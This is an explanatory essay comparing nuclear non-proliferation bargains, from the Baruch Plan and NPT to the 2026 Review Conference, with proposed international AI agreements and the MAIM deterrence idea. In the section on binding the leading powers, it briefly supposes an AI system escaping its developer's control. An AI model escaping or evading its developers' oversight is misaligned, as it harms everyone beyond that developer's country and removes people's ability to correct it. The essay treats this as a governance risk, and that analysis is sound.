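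Some of these explanations apply to AI better than others. A government may see little use for a bomb, but AI could bring economic growth, better public services and military advantages short of war. Alliances might help, since a country with dependable access to an ally's best models has less need to train its own. The American order of June 2026 made this dependence look riskier because it barred all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from two leading models.

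### Did civilian nuclear aid spread the bomb?

An AI bargain would probably offer technology in return for restraint, as the nuclear bargain does. Political scientists have tested whether the nuclear bargain backfired by helping countries towards a bomb, and their answers depend on what kind of help they count.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied the most dangerous kind of nuclear aid, which he calls sensitive nuclear assistance: help with designing a weapon, a significant supply of weapon-grade material, or help in building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He used a hazard model and data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to estimate how each factor changes the risk that a country without the bomb will acquire one in a given year. Sensitive assistance raised that risk by 711 per cent, or about eightfold. Having a steel industry and a large electricity supply raised it about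 thirtyfold.

The size of the first effect is uncertain because only nine countries acquired the bomb in that period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received such help. Kroenig lists 12 recipients. Of the other nine, North Korea tested a weapon later, and eight, including Japan, Brazil and Egypt, still have none. Sensitive help therefore seems to make a bomb much easier to get, but most recipients have not built one.

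Kroenig also found some support for the alliance explanation. His main model implies that a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state cut the risk by about 83 per cent, but the statistical evidence is weak. Among countries with active weapons programmes, he found no clear effect. This may mean that alliances do more to keep countries from starting a programme than to stop programmes already under way.

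The effect of ordinary civilian help is more disputed. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving peaceful aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk.

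Miller studied power stations instead of agreements and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year, compared with 0.20 per cent for other countries. The first rate is more than double the second, but it is based on only about four programme starts. Countries with nuclear power also tend to be richer and more industrial, which could explain why some of them sought weapons.

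Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, six of which adjusted for wealth and industry or for political conditions such as rivalries and alliances. He could not reliably distinguish the effect from zero in any of them, and seven of the nine estimates were negative. He acknowledges that the tests have limited power because such events are rare, so he could have missed a modest effect.

The two findings are compatible. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They could gain knowledge without becoming dependent on foreign suppliers, whereas a country with working power stations has more to lose. At the time of Miller's study, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country that relied on imported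 fuel could lose its supply if it was caught building a bomb. Intelligence agencies and inspectors could also monitor its reactors.

On this evidence, an AI bargain should offer something that members need to keep getting from suppliers. Chips suit this fairly well because they go out of date within a few years. Access to a model on a supplier's computers does too. Handing over model weights or training methods would be closer to Kroenig's sensitive assistance, because the recipient could keep them after breaking the agreement.

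### From the Baruch Plan to the NPT

The first attempt at a nuclear bargain would have bound every state, including the leading powers. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international atomic authority, based on the report by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues. Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

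The Soviet Union proposed the reverse, that states ban and destroy nuclear weapons before discussing controls. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Soviet leaders would have had to admit foreign inspectors and give up their weapons programme under Baruch's timetable while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet timetable would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what was happening in Soviet laboratories.

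In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it could not work without Soviet consent. Andrei Gromyko, who had spoken for the Soviet side, wrote decades later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood President Truman would not give up his. The Soviet Union tested its first weapon in 1949.

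The NPT succeeded two decades later by requiring much less of powerful states. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Serious negotiations began in 1965, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968.

In return for renouncing the bomb and accepting safeguards, members receive two promises. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members that can help to provide it. In Article VI, all members promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but the article sets no deadline. A country can also give up the bomb more safely if its neighbours do too. All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of the region.

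Many governments resented the treaty's division between five states that could keep nuclear weapons and everyone else. India refused to join, and later got access to civilian nuclear trade anyway. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave members without the bomb some leverage over the five. Those members gave up that leverage in 1995 by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely.

### The 2026 Review Conference

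Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The immediate obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, produced four drafts in four weeks and chose not to submit the last one for adoption.

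The United States then proposed saving only the paragraphs on improving the review process. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Japan supported the idea, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it. It adds that something else might have caused a breakdown if Iran had not.

Disarmament was a likely candidate. By the fourth draft, negotiators had removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, the growth and modernisation of arsenals, and a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. They had also cut a statement that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle the five recognised nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*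 (2026) criticised the five for "intransigence". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five not to assume that other states would keep their commitments if the five neglected their own.

Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes Viet calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may prove right, but the treaty's obligations do not depend on a final document, and North Korea is still the only member to have announced its withdrawal. Most members evidently find the treaty worth having, even though many think the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament.

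The conference also set a discouraging example for AI. Its first draft mentioned keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the fourth did not. Governments could not keep even this narrow limit on AI in the text, although they already had a treaty, a meeting and a draft to work from.

### What the AI bargains would offer

Two proposals from 2024 adapt the nuclear bargain most directly. In *Chips for Peace*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggests that the United States and its allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and using controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments. The name echoes Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace".

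Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement with a clearer role for inspectors. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether each country's regulation met them. Members would track their own advanced chips, prevent excessively risky training runs, and refuse to export large quantities of chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country that failed the check could try again later. The agreement could start with the few governments that control the chip supply chain, and others would have a reason to join because membership would let them buy chips in bulk.

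Governments received two much looser proposals in November 2026. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, Guterres asked for a global framework within a year.

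| Bargain | What members give up | Who checks | What members receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Nuclear weapons, except for five members | IAEA inspectors | Civilian technology and a promise of disarmament talks |
| Chips for Peace | Freedom to leave frontier AI unregulated | Mainly each member's own regulators | Shared benefits and access to chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Risky training runs and chip sales to non-compliant countries | An international agency | The right to buy advanced chips in bulk |
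| Paris Call | Some secrecy about tests and serious incidents | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Warnings from other signatories |
| Guterres's framework | Still to be negotiated | Some form of independent oversight | Still to be negotiated |

The two 2024 proposals offer a reward that can be taken away, which the Paris Call does not. A country expelled from Belfield's agreement would lose its supply of new chips, while a signatory that ignores the Paris Call loses some goodwill. But companies can sign the Paris Call immediately, and shared warnings about incidents may build the habit of reporting that a stricter agreement would need. The IAEA was also weak at first. It had no model agreement for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material until the early 1970s, more than a decade after it was founded.

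Belfield expects complaints about an unfair division, like those about the NPT, and names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large chip buyers that might object. He also thinks China would probably stay outside the agency because of general hostility, Chinese anger at export controls and Western fears of spying. But he argues that his agreement would at least give China a route back to advanced chips, which the 2024 controls did not.

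That answer is weaker now because, since January 2026, the United States has been willing to license sales of H200s to China without inspecting Chinese AI development. A supplier that sells chips on those terms has less to offer in return for inspection. To make the Secure Chips Agreement attractive, Washington would have to tighten its terms for countries that refuse safeguards and relax its terms for any country that accepts them, including a rival. Tighter terms would upset chip companies, and looser terms would upset those who want to preserve the American lead.

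In *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, Hatz identifies more basic obstacles. AI has no obvious equivalent of weapon-grade uranium, so the parties would struggle to agree on what they were giving up. Nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced model is safe, and competition makes it hard for a leader to promise credibly that it will put safety first. Restricting chips might also deepen the division between blocs and encourage an arms race.

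Hatz prefers "if-then commitments", under which developers could keep scaling until tests found a pre-agreed dangerous ability, and would then have to stop or add safeguards. The leaders would give up less at the start, which makes these commitments easier to accept. But the hardest moment would come later, when a government would have to restrain its best developer just as that developer had found something powerful.

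### Could an agreement bind the leaders?

The most serious problem with these bargains is that the NPT mainly restrained countries without the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union could support it while continuing their own arms race, and by the end of the Cold War they had a combined 57,000 nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that worked the same way would leave the most capable developers free to continue, although they are the most likely to create new dangers. To deal with those dangers, an agreement would have to bind the United States and China, which are rivals.

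The better precedent is therefore arms control between the superpowers. In 1972 they agreed to limit missiles and missile defences, and in 1987 they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. But by then each side had built enough weapons to destroy the other, so neither had to give up a chance of winning the race. A government that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage may think a pause would mean giving up that chance.

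Supporters of an agreement reply that the leaders may also share a danger. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, or helped a terrorist cause an epidemic, the harm would spread beyond the developer's country. Each power would then have a reason to hold back and to want its rival to do the same.

A simple model shows when that reply holds. Suppose two equal powers each choose whether to race or pause. A power that races alone gains 100 points, and the other loses 100. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each power that races also adds some chance of a disaster in which both would lose 1,000 points. The table shows one power's average result at two levels of risk. All the figures are invented.

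| Its choice | Rival pauses, 5% risk | Rival races, 5% risk | Rival pauses, 20% risk | Rival races, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −150 | 0 | −300 |
| Race | +50 | −100 | −100 | −400 |

At a 5 per cent risk, each power does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and end up at −100, although each would have been better off if both had paused and stayed at 0. An agreement would help, but each would be tempted to break it, so they would need good inspections and a penalty for cheating. At a 20 per cent risk, each power does better by pausing, even if its rival races. The better choice switches from racing to pausing at 10 per cent, where the expected loss from the disaster equals the advantage of being the only one to race.

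Shared danger can produce restraint, but only if governments believe the danger is large compared with what they could gain. Otherwise they still need verification, and most of the systems for verifying data centres have not been built. Governments may also disagree about the risk. If one government puts it at 20 per cent and another at 5, the first may pause while the second continues.

Beliefs can change after a shock. Robichaud points out that nuclear controls took about three decades to become strong, and that India's 1974 nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 prompted much of the tightening. He advises against despairing if the first AI rules look weak. His advice is reasonable if early accidents are small enough to learn from, but a slow start would do much more harm if the first serious accident were a catastrophe.

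Private ownership of AI companies is probably less of an obstacle to an agreement than it seems. Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes and could commit them directly, whereas Washington would have to commit companies with investors, customers and lobbyists. But American officials made Anthropic switch off two models with one letter, and China's government has many ways to influence Chinese companies. Private ownership may matter more before an agreement, when companies can lobby against it, than afterwards. Some might lobby for one, since a company that wants to slow down has little reason to do so unless its competitors do too.

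### What happens when a state cheats or leaves

The IAEA cannot punish anyone. If its board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, the board reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto these measures, so the council is most useful against countries without an ally among them.

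North Korea severely tested this system. According to Miller, it began secretly building a reactor around 1980, and American intelligence noticed two years later. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. The agency's analysis suggested that North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs by then.

The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA asked for a special inspection, but suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the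 inspectors and, in January 2003, announced that its withdrawal would take effect almost at once because only one day of its 1993 notice period remained.

The IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council the next month. The council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. The exit clause let North Korea collect knowledge and material as a member and then leave with both. Arms Control Today reported in its October 2026 issue that the IAEA had referred Iran to the council.

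An AI agreement with the same withdrawal clause would have a similar problem. A country with 43,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months, so it could start training the day it gave notice and have a new model by the time its obligations ended. It would also keep the model and the chips it had bought as a member, even if suppliers then stopped selling to it. Negotiators could reduce the problem by requiring a longer notice period or, as Belfield suggests for a later stage, chips that need regular electronic permission to keep working.

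Referral to the Security Council would be even less useful against the leading AI powers, because the United States and China can both veto its action. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for nuclear violations to prevent this kind of blocking, and his failure suggests that today's permanent members would reject a similar clause for AI.

Some states have used force when diplomacy failed. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The first strike had mixed results. Iraq moved to secret enrichment, which went largely unnoticed abroad. American analysts had been looking for a reactor. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) found that fear of retaliation or condemnation does not explain why states refrain from such attacks. States are more likely to attack when they believe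 the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways.

Accepting inspections does not reliably protect a country from attack. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes in its introduction that many of the programmes states targeted were peaceful and under IAEA safeguards.

### Threatening a rival's AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that the leading AI powers restrain one another through threats to attack each other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state seemed close to dominance through AI, its rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoiled its training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. Since each power would expect this, none would try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think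 the leading powers are already in roughly this position and could make it safer by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

MAIM is attractive because it deals with the leaders directly and does not require them to trust each other, sign a treaty or give up a veto. It also fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that states will accept serious consequences to stop a programme they consider threatening.

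The comparison with mutual assured destruction is weak, however. A nuclear-armed state threatens to retaliate for an attack that would be hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, based on its own judgment about what a rival's computers are doing. Outsiders can't reliably tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary training run, and they might not see an algorithmic breakthrough at all. A state could attack too early and start a war over a harmless project, or wait too long.

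MAIM has more in common with the Israeli strikes of 1981 and 2007, but that comparison is discouraging too. Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964 and decided against it. An attack on data centres in the United States or China today would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state. Covert sabotage would be less dangerous, but it might delay a project by only weeks, and it could not remove copies of the model weights that the developer had already stored elsewhere.

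David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need earlier and clearer limits than Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Their proposal treats rapidly self-improving AI as a main trigger for sabotage, but by then a rival might have little time to notice and respond. A limit on the size of training runs would be crossed sooner, and breaches would be easier to detect, though better algorithms would gradually make it less effective.

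To enforce a limit on AI scaling by threatening sabotage, rivals would need information about each other's data centres, which inspectors could supply more safely than spies. The threat might therefore give both governments a reason to accept inspections, if they believed that inspections would make an attack less likely. The bombing of safeguarded nuclear sites in Iran would make that harder to believe.
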